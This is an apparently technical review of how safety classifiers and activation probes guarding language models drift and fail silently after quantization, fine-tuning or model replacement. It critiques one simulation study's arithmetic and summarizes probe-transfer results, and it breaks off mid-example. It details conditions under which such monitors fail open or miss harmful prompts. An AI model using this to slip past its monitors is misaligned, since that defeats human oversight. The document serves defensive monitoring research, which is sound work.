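# Drift monitoring and retraining of safety classifiers after model updates

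## The three recommendations and the classifiers they apply to

A safety classifier is a model that scores a prompt or response as harmful or harmless, so that the system around a deployed language model can block the text, log it or escalate it to a person. Developers often compress the language model it protects, called the host model, fine-tune it or replace it with a newer release, and they frequently leave the classifier as it was. If the classifier takes its input from inside the host model, such a change can cause a silent failure, which is a loss of accuracy that raises no alarm. The software still runs, every request still gets a score between 0 and 1, and no error appears in any log, but the scores may no longer have much to do with harm.

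In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (March 2026), Sahoo, Jain and colleagues recommend that operators monitor drift continuously, retrain the classifier after every model update, and not rely on confidence scores alone. When they simulated small changes in the vectors a classifier takes as input, its performance fell to chance while its mean confidence dropped by only 14%.

Monitoring drift continuously means comparing the live system against a baseline on a schedule. An operator might pass a fixed set of texts through the system every day and raise an alarm when the vectors or scores have moved by more than an agreed amount. Retraining after every update means that before users reach the updated model, someone runs labelled prompts through it, collects the new vectors, refits the classifier, sets a new threshold and tests the result. As worded, the recommendation exempts no update, so a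 team that ships a fine-tune every week retrains every week. The warning about confidence means that steady average confidence does not show that the classifier still works. For that, the operator needs labelled examples or some other outside check.

The three recommendations are for classifiers whose input can shift when a model changes. Sahoo and colleagues had in mind classifiers trained on the embeddings of a language model that developers keep updating. Many safety classifiers work differently, and how much of the advice applies to each depends on its design.

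### Three designs

A text-level guard reads the prompt or the reply as plain text. It can be a language model trained for moderation, such as Llama Guard, WildGuard or ShieldGemma, or a general-purpose model instructed to judge whether a request is harmful. Duan (2026) notes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that such guards are easy to reuse from one host model to the next but have no access to the host's internal state before it produces output. Updating the host doesn't change the guard's weights, but the guard can also be updated. Alam, Ahad and colleagues report in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* that Llama Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian can lose their safety alignment after fine-tuning on benign data, with no attacker involved. An operator who fine-tunes a guard for a new domain has therefore updated a safety classifier, even if the host stays the same.

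An activation probe reads the host model's internals. On its way to an answer, a language model turns a text into long lists of numbers. Such a list is an embedding, and an embedding read from inside the host model is also called an activation. The probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes the activations at one layer, averages them over the tokens of the prompt (or keeps only the last token), rescales each coordinate and computes

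s = w · x + b,

where x is the rescaled activation vector, w holds one weight per coordinate and b is an offset. The function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the raw score s into a probability of harm. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, puts the requirements at a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input. The appeal is mostly cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that the host has computed its activations anyway, whereas a second language model of comparable size, watching every request, could double the bill.

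The drawback is that the classifier depends on one particular checkpoint. Its weights w, offset b, rescaling means and standard deviations, choice of layer and threshold all come from the old model. In a frozen classifier, these stay fixed when a model update changes x.

The remaining design also runs a small classifier on embeddings, but takes them from a separate embedding model. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2024) pairs Snowflake's embedding model with a random forest, a classifier that takes the vote of many decision trees. *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (2024) does much the same with OpenAI's embeddings, and its random forest reached a precision of 86.65% and a recall of 86.96%. Swapping the host model doesn't change these embeddings, but swapping the embedding model does, which puts the classifier in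 the same position as an activation probe after a host model swap.

The embedding model's version therefore needs to be pinned. Google's *Embeddings* documentation lists the older gemini-embedding-001 as still available for text-only use, so customers can keep using it. The page for its newer model, *gemini embedding 2 preview*, lists an adjustable output length of 128 to 3,072 numbers, so a vector of the expected length could still have come from a different model.

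### What an update changes

The word "update" covers several kinds of change to a model. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, to make the model cheaper to serve. Fine-tuning continues training on new examples, often through a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original ones stay fixed. A larger change is to build a successor from the same base model, such as a chat model or a reasoning model distilled by training the base on a stronger model's written-out reasoning. Developers may also pretrain a new model, which shares no weights with its predecessor.

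In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) count the released configuration and, for chat models, the prompt format as part of a model update, along with the weights. For example, the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1 adds a default system block that was not in Llama 3, so the same user message has different text before it.

| Update | Text-level guard | Activation probe on the host | Classifier on separate embeddings |
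|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Same prompts; replies may differ slightly | Activations shift, usually by little | Same vectors for the same text |
| Fine-tuning | Same prompts; replies may change in content and style | Activations move; the vector keeps its length | Same vectors for the same text; replies may change |
| Successor from the same base | Same prompts; replies may change a good deal | Activations move, often further; the probe still runs | Same vectors for the same text; replies may change a good deal |
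| Newly pretrained model | Same prompts; new replies | Unrelated coordinates; an error if the width differs, arbitrary scores if it matches | Same vectors for the same text; new replies |
| Unannounced provider change | Replies may change without notice; so may a guard that the provider hosts | Normally not available to an API customer, who receives no activations | Vectors change if the provider altered the embedding model |

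Most of the problems are in the probe column, though they vary a lot by row. Duan found that most frozen probes worked nearly as well after quantization, but often not after fine-tuning. Duan's definition of an update requires the same architecture and tokenizer interface, which keeps the layers aligned, so it does not cover a newly pretrained model. Tsatsos applied probes from four base models to their chat and distilled successors and found that ranking quality stayed about the same. There is much less reason to expect probes to transfer between different bases. Tsatsos cites earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on deliberately backdoored models, in which a direction that exposed the backdoor transferred between models with the same base but not between models with different bases.

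A probe stops with an error if the new model has a different width, which is the number of coordinates in its activation vectors. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, has a width of 3,584, while the larger Qwen2.5-14B has a width of 5,120, and a probe with 3,584 weights cannot multiply a vector of 5,120 numbers. Shire and Kim had to leave the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 out of their measurements for this reason. A new model with the same width as the old one is a worse problem, because no error reveals the mismatch. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both have 4,096 coordinates, so a probe fitted to one will run on the other and return a probability for every prompt, even though coordinate 17 in one model is unrelated to coordinate 17 in the other. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) explores a way around this by translating each model's activations into a shared space where one probe can serve several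 models.

The last row of the table undercuts the advice to retrain after every update, because operators can follow it only if they know an update has happened. *Silent Updates* (2026) collects earlier studies in which deployed models and commercial interfaces changed substantially, often without notice to users. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible causes, including fine-tuning, quantization, distillation, further reinforcement learning and a new system prompt. Providers do offer version-pinned endpoints, which suggest that the underlying model will stay the same, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) finds that third parties mostly do not monitor these services.

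### Drift in the vectors, in the traffic and in the policy

"Drift" has at least two meanings in this literature, and they call for different remedies. Representation drift is a change in the embeddings of the same texts because the model that produces them has changed. Traffic drift is a change in what users send or what the host model writes, while the classifier and its embeddings stay the same. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its list of failures, between a provider's silent update and a shift in the inputs.

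Traffic drift can occur without a model update. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, describe toxic users who adopt coded language, pick new targets and adapt to enforcement. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts do badly on very long ones. Tsatsos reports that a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one public test set caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in another, with the same probe on the same base model. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes an alarm for classifiers whose inputs have moved away from what they were built for, a failure it also calls silent.

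A host update can cause both kinds of drift at once. It shifts the activations and changes the replies, so a text-level guard that screens replies receives unfamiliar text even though its own weights have not changed. For such a guard, a host update is a reason to measure again, but a weaker reason to retrain.

When an operator changes its policy to forbid or allow a category of request, the old labels for that category become wrong, and so does a classifier that reproduces them perfectly. Shire and Kim decided against using successive Llama Guard releases as main test cases because the list of hazards had changed along with the model, which would have mixed the effects of the two changes.

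Stored texts help to tell these cases apart. If the same texts produce different vectors before and after the update, the representation has drifted. If the vectors match but recent requests look unlike the stored ones, the traffic has drifted. If neither has drifted but reviewers disagree with the classifier more than they used to, the policy is the next thing to check.

### The usual measures, on fifteen prompts

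A made-up example shows what the standard measures detect and what they miss. An operator has ten harmless and five harmful prompts, and a probe assigns each one the probability of harm shown in the middle column. An update to the host model then adds the same amount to every raw score s. This multiplies the odds of "harmful" by four and gives the new probabilities in the right column.

| Prompts | Before the update | After the update |
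|---|---|---|
| Ten harmless | 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.18, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 | 0.08, 0.14, 0.17, 0.26, 0.31, 0.41, 0.47, 0.63, 0.77, 0.90 |
| Five harmful | 0.40, 0.75, 0.82, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.92, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 |

The threshold is the score at which the system acts. Operators can set it using only harmless prompts, as Shire and Kim do when they choose a threshold that flags at most 1% of them. The share of harmless prompts flagged is the false-positive rate. With only ten harmless prompts, the smallest possible target for this rate is 10%. Before the update, a threshold of 0.60 meets that target because it flags only one harmless prompt, which scores 0.70. It also flags four of the five harmful prompts, so recall at a 10% false-positive rate is 80%.

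AUC is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, so it does not depend on the threshold. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. The example has 5 × 10 = 50 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The harmful prompt at 0.40 scores below two harmless ones, and in the other 48 pairs the harmful prompt scores higher, so the AUC is 48/50, or 0.96.

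After the update, the order of the fifteen prompts is the same, so the AUC is still 0.96, but the frozen threshold of 0.60 now flags three harmless prompts instead of one. Shire and Kim call this failing closed, meaning that the false-positive rate has at least doubled. A guardrail fails open when the rate falls by at least half. A shift of the same size in the other direction would put the harmful prompts at 0.14, 0.43, 0.53, 0.69 and 0.83. The AUC would still be 0.96 and no harmless prompt would reach the threshold, but the system would catch two of the five harmful prompts. Shire and Kim measured failures in both directions on released models, with AUC nearly unchanged.

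Recall at a fixed false-positive rate can mislead after an update. Recomputing it after the upward shift gives 80% again, because the definition allows a new threshold, such as 0.85. The figure therefore describes what the classifier could achieve after a reset rather than how it performs at the threshold in force. Duan records recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, and Shire and Kim note that this does not show how many harmless prompts a frozen threshold flags after an update.

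Confidence is the probability that the classifier assigns to the class it predicts. If the threshold is 0.5, a score of 0.95 means the classifier predicts "harmful" with confidence 0.95, and a score of 0.10 means it predicts "harmless" with confidence 0.90. Sahoo and colleagues use "silent failure" more narrowly, to mean an error made with confidence above 0.8, such as classifying the harmless prompt that ends up at 0.90 as harmful.

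Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are right. Before the update, the classifier labels five prompts harmful with a mean confidence of 82%, and four of them (80%) are harmful. After the update, it labels eight prompts harmful with a mean confidence of 86%, but only five (63%) are harmful, so false alarms rise from one to three. Pooling all fifteen prompts hides this decline because overall calibration improves. Mean confidence is 82% and accuracy 87% before the update, and both are 80% after it.

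## The simulation study behind the recommendations

The three recommendations come from a study that simulated model updates rather than performing any. Sahoo and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's embeddings, altered the embeddings of the test texts with random numbers to imitate an update, and measured how much worse the unchanged classifier did. The results therefore apply to deployed systems only if real updates change embeddings in a similar way and by a similar amount. The paper's abstract gives that amount as about one degree, but this figure is wrong by a factor of about thirty for one of the three kinds of drift.

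### Ten thousand comments and three kinds of artificial drift

The texts come from Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments on news sites that human raters have scored for toxicity. Sahoo and colleagues took 10,000 of them, half toxic and half not, using a toxicity score of 0.5 as the threshold. They trained on 7,000, kept 1,000 for validation and tested on 2,000. "Harmful" in this study therefore means a rude or hateful comment, which is quite different from a dangerous request to a chatbot.

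They cut each comment off at 256 tokens and took the vector that a Qwen language model computes at the last token. The model reads from left to right, so only the vector at the last token can reflect the whole text. They scaled every vector to length 1, then standardized each coordinate with the mean and standard deviation of the training set. The classifier is a logistic regression, which computes its score with the same formula as an activation probe.

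After training, they froze the classifier and applied drift to the test embeddings. A single number σ sets the size of the drift. If z is the original embedding, the three kinds are:

- **Gaussian drift:** z + ε, where every coordinate of ε is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It represents training noise or quantization error.
- **Directional drift:** z + σv, where v is one random direction of length 1, the same for all texts and all checkpoints. It represents the systematic shift that fine-tuning might cause.
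- **Subspace drift:** (cos θ)z + (sin θ)Qz, where Q is a random rotation (possibly with a reflection) and θ is σ times 90 degrees. It represents a change of architecture.

In each case they scaled the result back to length 1. They raised σ in equal steps from 0 to 0.10 or 0.15 over six or eight simulated checkpoints, using a single random seed.

### The reported collapse

Without drift, the classifier had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.90. At a drift of 0.028, the AUC was about 0.50, which is chance level. In the abstract, Sahoo and colleagues place the fall from 85% to 50% at a drift of 0.02. Sampling error doesn't explain the drop, because the standard error of an AUC is about 0.01 with 2,000 balanced test comments.

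The paper also describes a cliff, with the classifier working at a drift of 0.01 and failing by 0.02, but the steps it lists are too coarse to show one. With eight checkpoints from 0 to 0.15, the setting in its table of parameters, the first measurement after zero is at 0.021. With six checkpoints, it is at 0.02 if the range ends at 0.10 and at 0.03 if it ends at 0.15. With eight checkpoints up to 0.10, the first two measurements after zero are at 0.014 and 0.029. None of these schedules includes 0.01, and only the last has a point strictly between 0.01 and 0.02. Unless there was also a finer sweep, the data show a working classifier at zero drift and a broken one a step or two later, but not how steeply it declines in between.

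### One degree or thirty-one

The checks from here on are arithmetic on the formulas that Sahoo and colleagues printed, and the results are not theirs.

Under Gaussian drift, a σ of 0.02 turns an embedding by about 31 degrees, not the claimed one degree. σ is the size of the noise in each coordinate, and the authors use embeddings with 896 coordinates, so by Pythagoras the whole noise vector has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.60. The embedding has length 1, and two random directions in so many dimensions are almost exactly at right angles. The noise and the embedding therefore form the short sides of a right triangle, and the embedding turns by the angle whose tangent is 0.60, which is about 31 degrees.

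Comparing the noise with individual coordinates leads to the same conclusion. The squares of the embedding's 896 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√896, or 0.033, in size. Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.02 is 60% of that. Turning the embedding by one degree would take a σ of about 0.0006.

An angle of one degree is correct for directional drift, where σ is the length of the whole added vector. Most likely, someone calculated the angle for directional drift and applied it to every kind. The table gives the approximate angle for each kind at the same σ.

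| Drift σ | Gaussian | Directional | Subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17° | 0.6° | 0.9° |
| 0.02 | 31° | 1.1° | 1.8° |
| 0.028 | 40° | 1.6° | 2.5° |
| 0.15 | 77° | 8.5° | 13.5° |

The same value of σ is therefore a large disturbance in one column and a small one in the other two. It is unsurprising that a classifier fails when its inputs turn by 31 degrees in random directions, but the abstract leaves readers with the impression that it fails at one degree, which would be alarming.

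Gaussian drift also differs in kind from a model update. An updated model is still a function of the text, so two nearly identical comments will normally get nearly identical new vectors. Independent noise, if interpreted as a fresh draw for every comment, moves the two vectors in unrelated directions. This destroys information, and retraining cannot recover all of it. A known rotation or a fixed shift destroys no information, apart from the small effect of rescaling, and a classifier refitted to the moved embeddings could do as well as the old one did. The collapse is therefore most believable for the kind of drift that retraining would help least, which is a problem for a paper that recommends retraining. Large angles also need not ruin a classifier, since Tsatsos's probes kept their ranking quality in released models despite rotation.

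### A shift that should leave the ranking alone

Directional drift adds the same vector σv to every embedding. Because the classifier is linear, this shifts every score by nearly the same amount. As in the example with fifteen prompts, the threshold might need resetting, but the AUC should stay about the same.

The word "nearly" is needed because the final rescaling to length 1 divides each embedding by a slightly different number. At σ = 0.02, those numbers typically differ by about a tenth of a percent. Differences that small seem unlikely to scramble the ranking of 2,000 comments.

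Yet Sahoo and colleagues report a collapse in AUC under directional drift too, which is inconsistent with the printed formula. Making v too long by mistake wouldn't explain the collapse, because a larger constant still leaves the order mostly intact. The code may have drawn a new vector for each comment without scaling it to length 1, which would turn directional drift into Gaussian drift, but this is a guess. Until someone reproduces the result, it is poor evidence that a uniform shift ruins a classifier's ranking.

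### The signal-to-noise argument

The appendix to the paper contains a theoretical explanation of the collapse. When noise ε is added to an embedding, the score becomes (w · z + b) + w · ε. The part in brackets is the signal. The remaining part is noise with standard deviation ‖w‖σ, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Sahoo and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as the squared signal divided by the variance of the noise. They assume that a typical score has size 1 and that ‖w‖ is about √d, with d the number of coordinates, which gives

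signal-to-noise ratio ≈ 1/(dσ²) = 1/(896 × 0.0004) ≈ 2.79.

They compare this with a reliability threshold of about 3, below which, they write, classification degrades to chance.

A ratio of 2.79 means that the signal still has almost three times the power of the noise, so chance performance would be strange. A simple model shows what to expect instead. Suppose the scores of toxic and harmless comments follow two bell curves of equal width τ, placed symmetrically around zero with their centres a distance Δ apart. Then

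AUC = Φ(Δ / (τ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A starting AUC of 0.87, inside the reported range, requires Δ = 1.59τ. If the average squared score is 1, as in the appendix, τ² comes to 0.61. The noise adds 1/2.79, or 0.36, to the variance of each bell curve and widens both, which multiplies the argument of Φ by √(0.61/0.97). The AUC falls from 0.87 to about 0.81.

The decline is also smooth, with no abrupt change at a ratio of 3. The same calculation gives 0.85 at a drift of 0.01, 0.78 at 0.028 and 0.58 at 0.15, the largest drift in the study.

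The reported collapse under Gaussian noise may still be real, because the calculation in the appendix omits the classifier's standardization step. Before computing a score, the classifier divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which is typically no more than 0.033 for embeddings of length 1, so the noise grows by a factor of at least 30. The noise in the score then has a standard deviation of at least about 0.6 × ‖w‖, and its effect on the AUC depends on how large the weights are. If ‖w‖ really is √896, or about 30, the bell-curve model gives an AUC of 0.52, which is about chance. If ‖w‖ is 3, with typical scores still of size 1, it gives 0.67.

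The printed training formula makes a weight vector length of 30 impossible. It minimizes the average loss plus λ‖w‖², with λ = 1. A classifier with all its weights at zero already achieves an average loss of ln 2, about 0.69, so the best solution cannot have ‖w‖² above 0.69 or a length above 0.83. Sahoo and colleagues describe λ = 1 as the default of scikit-learn, the Python library they used, but that library's default adds up the losses instead of averaging them. For 7,000 examples, the default corresponds to a λ of about 0.00007 in the printed formula, which allows much larger weights. The code probably used the library's default, which would make the printed formula a slip. Anyone rerunning the experiment could print the length of the trained weight vector, which would settle how much noise this classifier can tolerate.

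The number of coordinates is doubtful as well. Sahoo and colleagues give the embedding width as 896 for Qwen3-0.6B and 1,024 for Qwen3-4B. Qwen, which developed both models, lists widths of 1,024 and 2,560 for the embedding models it built on them, and its configuration file for Qwen3-4B itself also gives 2,560. The embedding models can return shorter vectors on request, so the smaller one could produce 896 numbers, but the paper describes the embedding as the model's full hidden state.

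The discrepancy changes little for the 0.6B model. With 1,024 coordinates, Gaussian noise of σ = 0.02 turns the embedding by 33 degrees instead of 31, and the ratio in the appendix drops to 2.44. The discrepancy matters more for the 4B model, whose embeddings have 2,560 coordinates. There the same noise is about as long as the embedding, the angle is 45 degrees and the ratio is just under 1. A given σ is therefore a harsher test for a model with more embedding coordinates, and an operator could not use this study's 0.02 as an alarm level for another system.

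### Base and instruction-tuned models

Sahoo and colleagues separately compared models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They report that toxic and harmless comments are 20% less separable in the instruction-tuned model's embeddings than in the base model's, and conclude that aligned systems are, paradoxically, harder to safeguard.

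The base model in this comparison has 0.6 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned model has 4 billion. They differ in size, width and training, and any of these could account for the 20%. Using a 4B base model would have made the comparison fair. Zhang, Li and colleagues mention in *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) that the Qwen3 models came out in both base and instruct versions, and Qwen offers a 4B base model for download. The smaller model may also not have been a base model, because the study's parameter table lists it as "Qwen-0.6B", while Qwen adds the suffix "Base" to the name of its pretrained-only 0.6B model.

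Separability also differs from the performance a classifier can achieve. The appendix defines three measures of separability. The silhouette score measures whether a text lies closer, on average, to texts of its own class than to texts of the other class. The Fisher ratio divides the squared distance between the two class averages by the spread within the classes. Class overlap is the share of texts that lie nearer to the wrong class average. The silhouette score and the Fisher ratio count spread in every direction of the embedding space, including directions unrelated to toxicity, which a linear classifier can learn to ignore.

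Suppose embeddings have 896 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes differ by 2 units in only one of them. The best linear classifier uses only that coordinate and reaches an AUC of 0.92, yet the silhouette score is about 0.001, which would normally suggest no separation. If the variance of the other 895 coordinates rises by a quarter, the silhouette score and the Fisher ratio both fall by 20%, but the best possible AUC is still 0.92. A richer model's embeddings may well vary more in ways unrelated to toxicity, and these two measures would then indicate lower separability even if the classifier performed just as well. To show that instruction tuning makes a model harder to guard, someone would have to train the same classifier on the base and instruct versions of one model and compare their recall on held-out texts.

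### What the authors leave open

The paper's list of critical unknowns begins with how large drift is when developers update models in production. Without this number, nobody can tell whether the simulated drift is typical of an update, rare, or far larger than any a released model has undergone, and the case for retraining after every update depends on the answer.

Sahoo and colleagues also ask whether the fragility affects embedding-based classifiers in general or only logistic regression, and whether the results carry over to other domains such as code safety or medical models. They also ask whether other alignment methods, such as Constitutional AI (training a model against a written set of principles), reduce separability, and whether simply monitoring the length of the embeddings could prevent silent failures. Their formulas imply that such monitoring would detect some kinds of drift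 much better than others. Before the final rescaling, Gaussian drift with σ = 0.02 lengthens an embedding by about 17%, which a monitor would easily detect, but directional drift with the same σ lengthens it by about 0.02%. After the rescaling, every embedding has length 1 again, so monitoring length at that point would detect no drift.

The simulation shows that a frozen linear classifier can lose all its ranking ability, with little drop in mean confidence, when its inputs move far enough. That is a good reason to test a classifier after an update. Whether it also needs retraining each time depends on how far and in which directions real updates move the embeddings. Researchers can measure this by running the same texts through the old and new versions of a released model.

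## What real model updates do to a frozen classifier

Duan trained activation probes on two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze the probes, updated each model in up to twelve ways, and scored the same held-out prompts again. Many probes got much worse after fine-tuning, but Tsatsos found almost no loss after changes that look larger, from a base model to a chat or reasoning model. The two results are compatible for geometric reasons, although a third study leaves part of the difference unexplained.

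### Two models, four monitors, twelve updates

Each of Duan's probes detects one of four properties of a prompt. The harmfulness probe separates harmful from harmless requests in WildGuardMix, a public moderation dataset. The privacy probe detects concrete personal information. The refusal probe uses XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe questions share alarming words with unsafe ones, as when "kill" refers to a Python process in one prompt and a person in another. The high-stakes probe uses synthetic prompts in matched low-stakes and high-stakes versions. Duan treats its results as a diagnostic, not as an estimate for real traffic.

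The probes read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt at six depths, from layer 4 to layer 24. For every model, monitor and layer, Duan trained five probes, each on a different sample of the training data. A "cell" is one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and sample, so the full design has 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells. Gemma had no public checkpoints for three of the quantization methods, which removed 360 cells and left 2,520.

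Five of the twelve updates are forms of quantization. The other seven use LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA (apart from a scaling constant). Duan set the rank, the width of the thin matrices, to 16. For a matrix of 3,584 by 3,584 numbers, that means training about 115,000 numbers instead of 12.8 million. Duan trained one adapter for general instruction following, one for refusing unsafe requests and one for rewriting text to remove personal information. Duan ran each adapter both attached to the model at runtime and merged permanently into its weights, which makes six updates. The seventh is another adapter for refusing unsafe requests, trained with QLoRA, which stores the base model in 4 bits and trains the adapter on top of it.

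Duan set two criteria for damage before the full run. A big drop is a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more. An operational failure is an AUC below 0.70 after the update, regardless of the AUC before it.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ (weights only) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
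| W8A8 (weights and activations) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, attached at runtime | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Of the 840 quantization cells, 1.9% had a big drop. The contrast with fine-tuning held when Duan moved the cutoff for a big drop between 0.03 and 0.07. The share of cells with a big drop stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every LoRA family. Duan's explanation is that engineers design quantization to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint and can rotate the model's internal coordinates.

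Merging the adapters made almost no difference. The cells with big drops were 98% the same for runtime and merged adapters, so the damage comes from the weight change and not from how the operator serves it. The merged rows therefore add little independent evidence. Without them, the fine-tuning results come from eight trained adapters, four per model, each tested with many overlapping probes. Duan's confidence interval for the LoRA rate, 40% to 47%, treats the 720 cells as independent, so it is too narrow. Duan repeated the safety adapter with three training seeds, and the median changes differed by at most 0.024, which rules out a single unlucky run. Still, the 43% rate describes these adapters and is not an estimate of the failure rate of fine-tuning in general.

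QLoRA's higher rate of 54% may partly reflect what the adapter learned, because it comes from a safety adapter alone, while the 43% rate is an average over three adapters with different purposes.

### Privacy probes and refusal probes

Across all updates, 57% of the privacy cells had a big drop, compared with 8% of the refusal cells. A third of the cells in each group are quantization cells, which account for only 16 of the 768 big drops. Excluding them from Duan's figures gives rates for fine-tuning alone of 85% for privacy and 12% for refusal, to within a few points.

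| Monitor | Median AUC before | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuning only | Separation lost (median, all updates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | 57% | 82–86% | 32% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | 36% | 50–54% | 12% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | 21% | 31% | 12% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | 8% | 8–12% | 8% |

The last column, also calculated from Duan's medians, corrects for a problem with the fixed cutoff of 0.05. A probe that starts with an AUC near 1 can lose more of its separation than other probes before the drop counts as big. In the bell-curve model, AUC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the two class averages in units of the spread within a class. If an update reduced every probe's d by a quarter, the refusal probe's AUC would fall from 0.993 to 0.967, which does not count as a big drop, but the privacy probe's would fall from 0.848 to 0.780, which does.

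Measured by separation, privacy probes are more fragile, but the other three monitors are much closer together than their big-drop rates suggest. These percentages are rough because the median starting AUC and the median change may not come from the same cells. The criterion for operational failure has the same bias. Privacy probes account for 179 of the 231 operational failures, and they also started closest to 0.70.

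Duan suggests that fine-tuning displaces narrow features of the text, such as concrete personal details, more easily than a broad theme like harm. Duan also points out that two of the seven fine-tuning conditions directly retrained how the model handles personal information, but that cannot be the whole reason. In the smaller set of cells Duan used to test repairs, privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 in AUC under each of three adapters, only one of which was the privacy adapter.

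AUC also understates what an operator with a strict threshold would lose. For the high-stakes monitor, the median AUC fell by 0.014, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. The same recall measure fell by 10 points for the harmfulness monitor. These recall figures are noisy because each monitor had about 150 harmless test prompts, so a 1% rate means only one or two were wrongly flagged. In a check of 12 cells, probes that read the model's replies lost 0.082 in AUC, while probes that read prompts lost 0.030.

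### Refitted probes recover the loss

A frozen probe can fail because the model no longer represents the property, or because the model represents it in a different direction. Duan tested this in 42 cells by training new probes on the updated model's activations. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. If a frozen probe had dropped from 0.95 to 0.85, a new probe with that recovery would reach about 0.948.

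In most of these cells, the signal had moved but a linear classifier could still read it. Because the result is a median, some cells may have recovered less of the signal, and 42 is a small sample next to 768 big drops. Still, the result suggests that retraining would work where an operator needs it. It may also be possible to repair the classifier with less effort by mapping the new activations back to the old coordinates.

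The recovery is hard to reconcile with the independent noise in the simulation study, because refitting could not have undone most of the damage from such noise. Sahoo and colleagues concede in their appendix that real updates may produce drift with different characteristics.

### Eight successors with almost no loss

For each of four base models, Tsatsos trained a probe on XSTest and applied it to two successors of that model without changing its weights or rescaling. One successor was the developer's own chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from the same base, using 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model.

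Tsatsos divided XSTest into eight groups of related prompt types and always tested the probe on a group it had not seen, to avoid rewarding probes that memorize phrasing. Tsatsos also measured how far the safety direction had turned. The safety direction runs from the average activation of the safe prompts to that of the unsafe ones.

| Base model | AUC on the base | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: change in AUC | Chat: rotation | Chat: change in AUC |
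|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

Distillation turned the safety direction by more than 30 degrees in every model family but changed the AUC by no more than 0.011. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Most of them turned by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

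Tsatsos also tested the same probes on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that contrasts toxic requests with harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes did about as well on the successors, with changes in AUC from −0.015 to +0.053. However, the base probes' AUC on this set was only 0.67 to 0.84, so it had less room to fall.

### How a probe survives a rotation of 30 degrees

A probe computes w · x + b, so its score changes only when the activation x moves along w. In a 4,096-dimensional space, 4,095 independent directions are at right angles to w, and moving x along any of them doesn't change the score.

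Suppose the safety direction initially lines up with w and then turns away by an angle θ. The gap between the classes, measured along w, shrinks by a factor of cos θ. This factor falls slowly at first, to 0.87 at 30 degrees and 0.82 at 35, and reaches 0.50 at 60. If both classes form round clouds of equal spread, d shrinks by the same factor. A probe with an AUC of 0.93 would then drop to 0.90 after a turn of 30 degrees, 0.89 after 35 and 0.77 after 60.

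The probes in Tsatsos's study did better than this, for two reasons. First, the classes were slightly easier to separate in the successors than in the base models. A probe trained directly on the distilled Qwen2.5-32B reached 0.958, against 0.931 for the base probe on the base model. Multiplying the separation that corresponds to 0.958 by the cosine of the 30.5-degree rotation gives an expected 0.932 for the transferred probe, so the easier separation alone would have offset the rotation. The transferred probe's measured score was higher, at 0.942.

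Second, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosines predict. This is consistent with part of the rotation going into directions orthogonal to w. Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory, and it did not hold consistently for the chat models.

A rotation of the same size can also ruin a probe, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others. In a made-up model with three independent coordinates, coordinate 1 separates the classes, with averages 2 units apart and a standard deviation of 1. Coordinate 2 reflects the prompt's topic, which is unrelated to harm, and has a standard deviation of 5. Coordinate 3 is also unrelated to harm but has a standard deviation of only 1. The best probe uses only coordinate 1.

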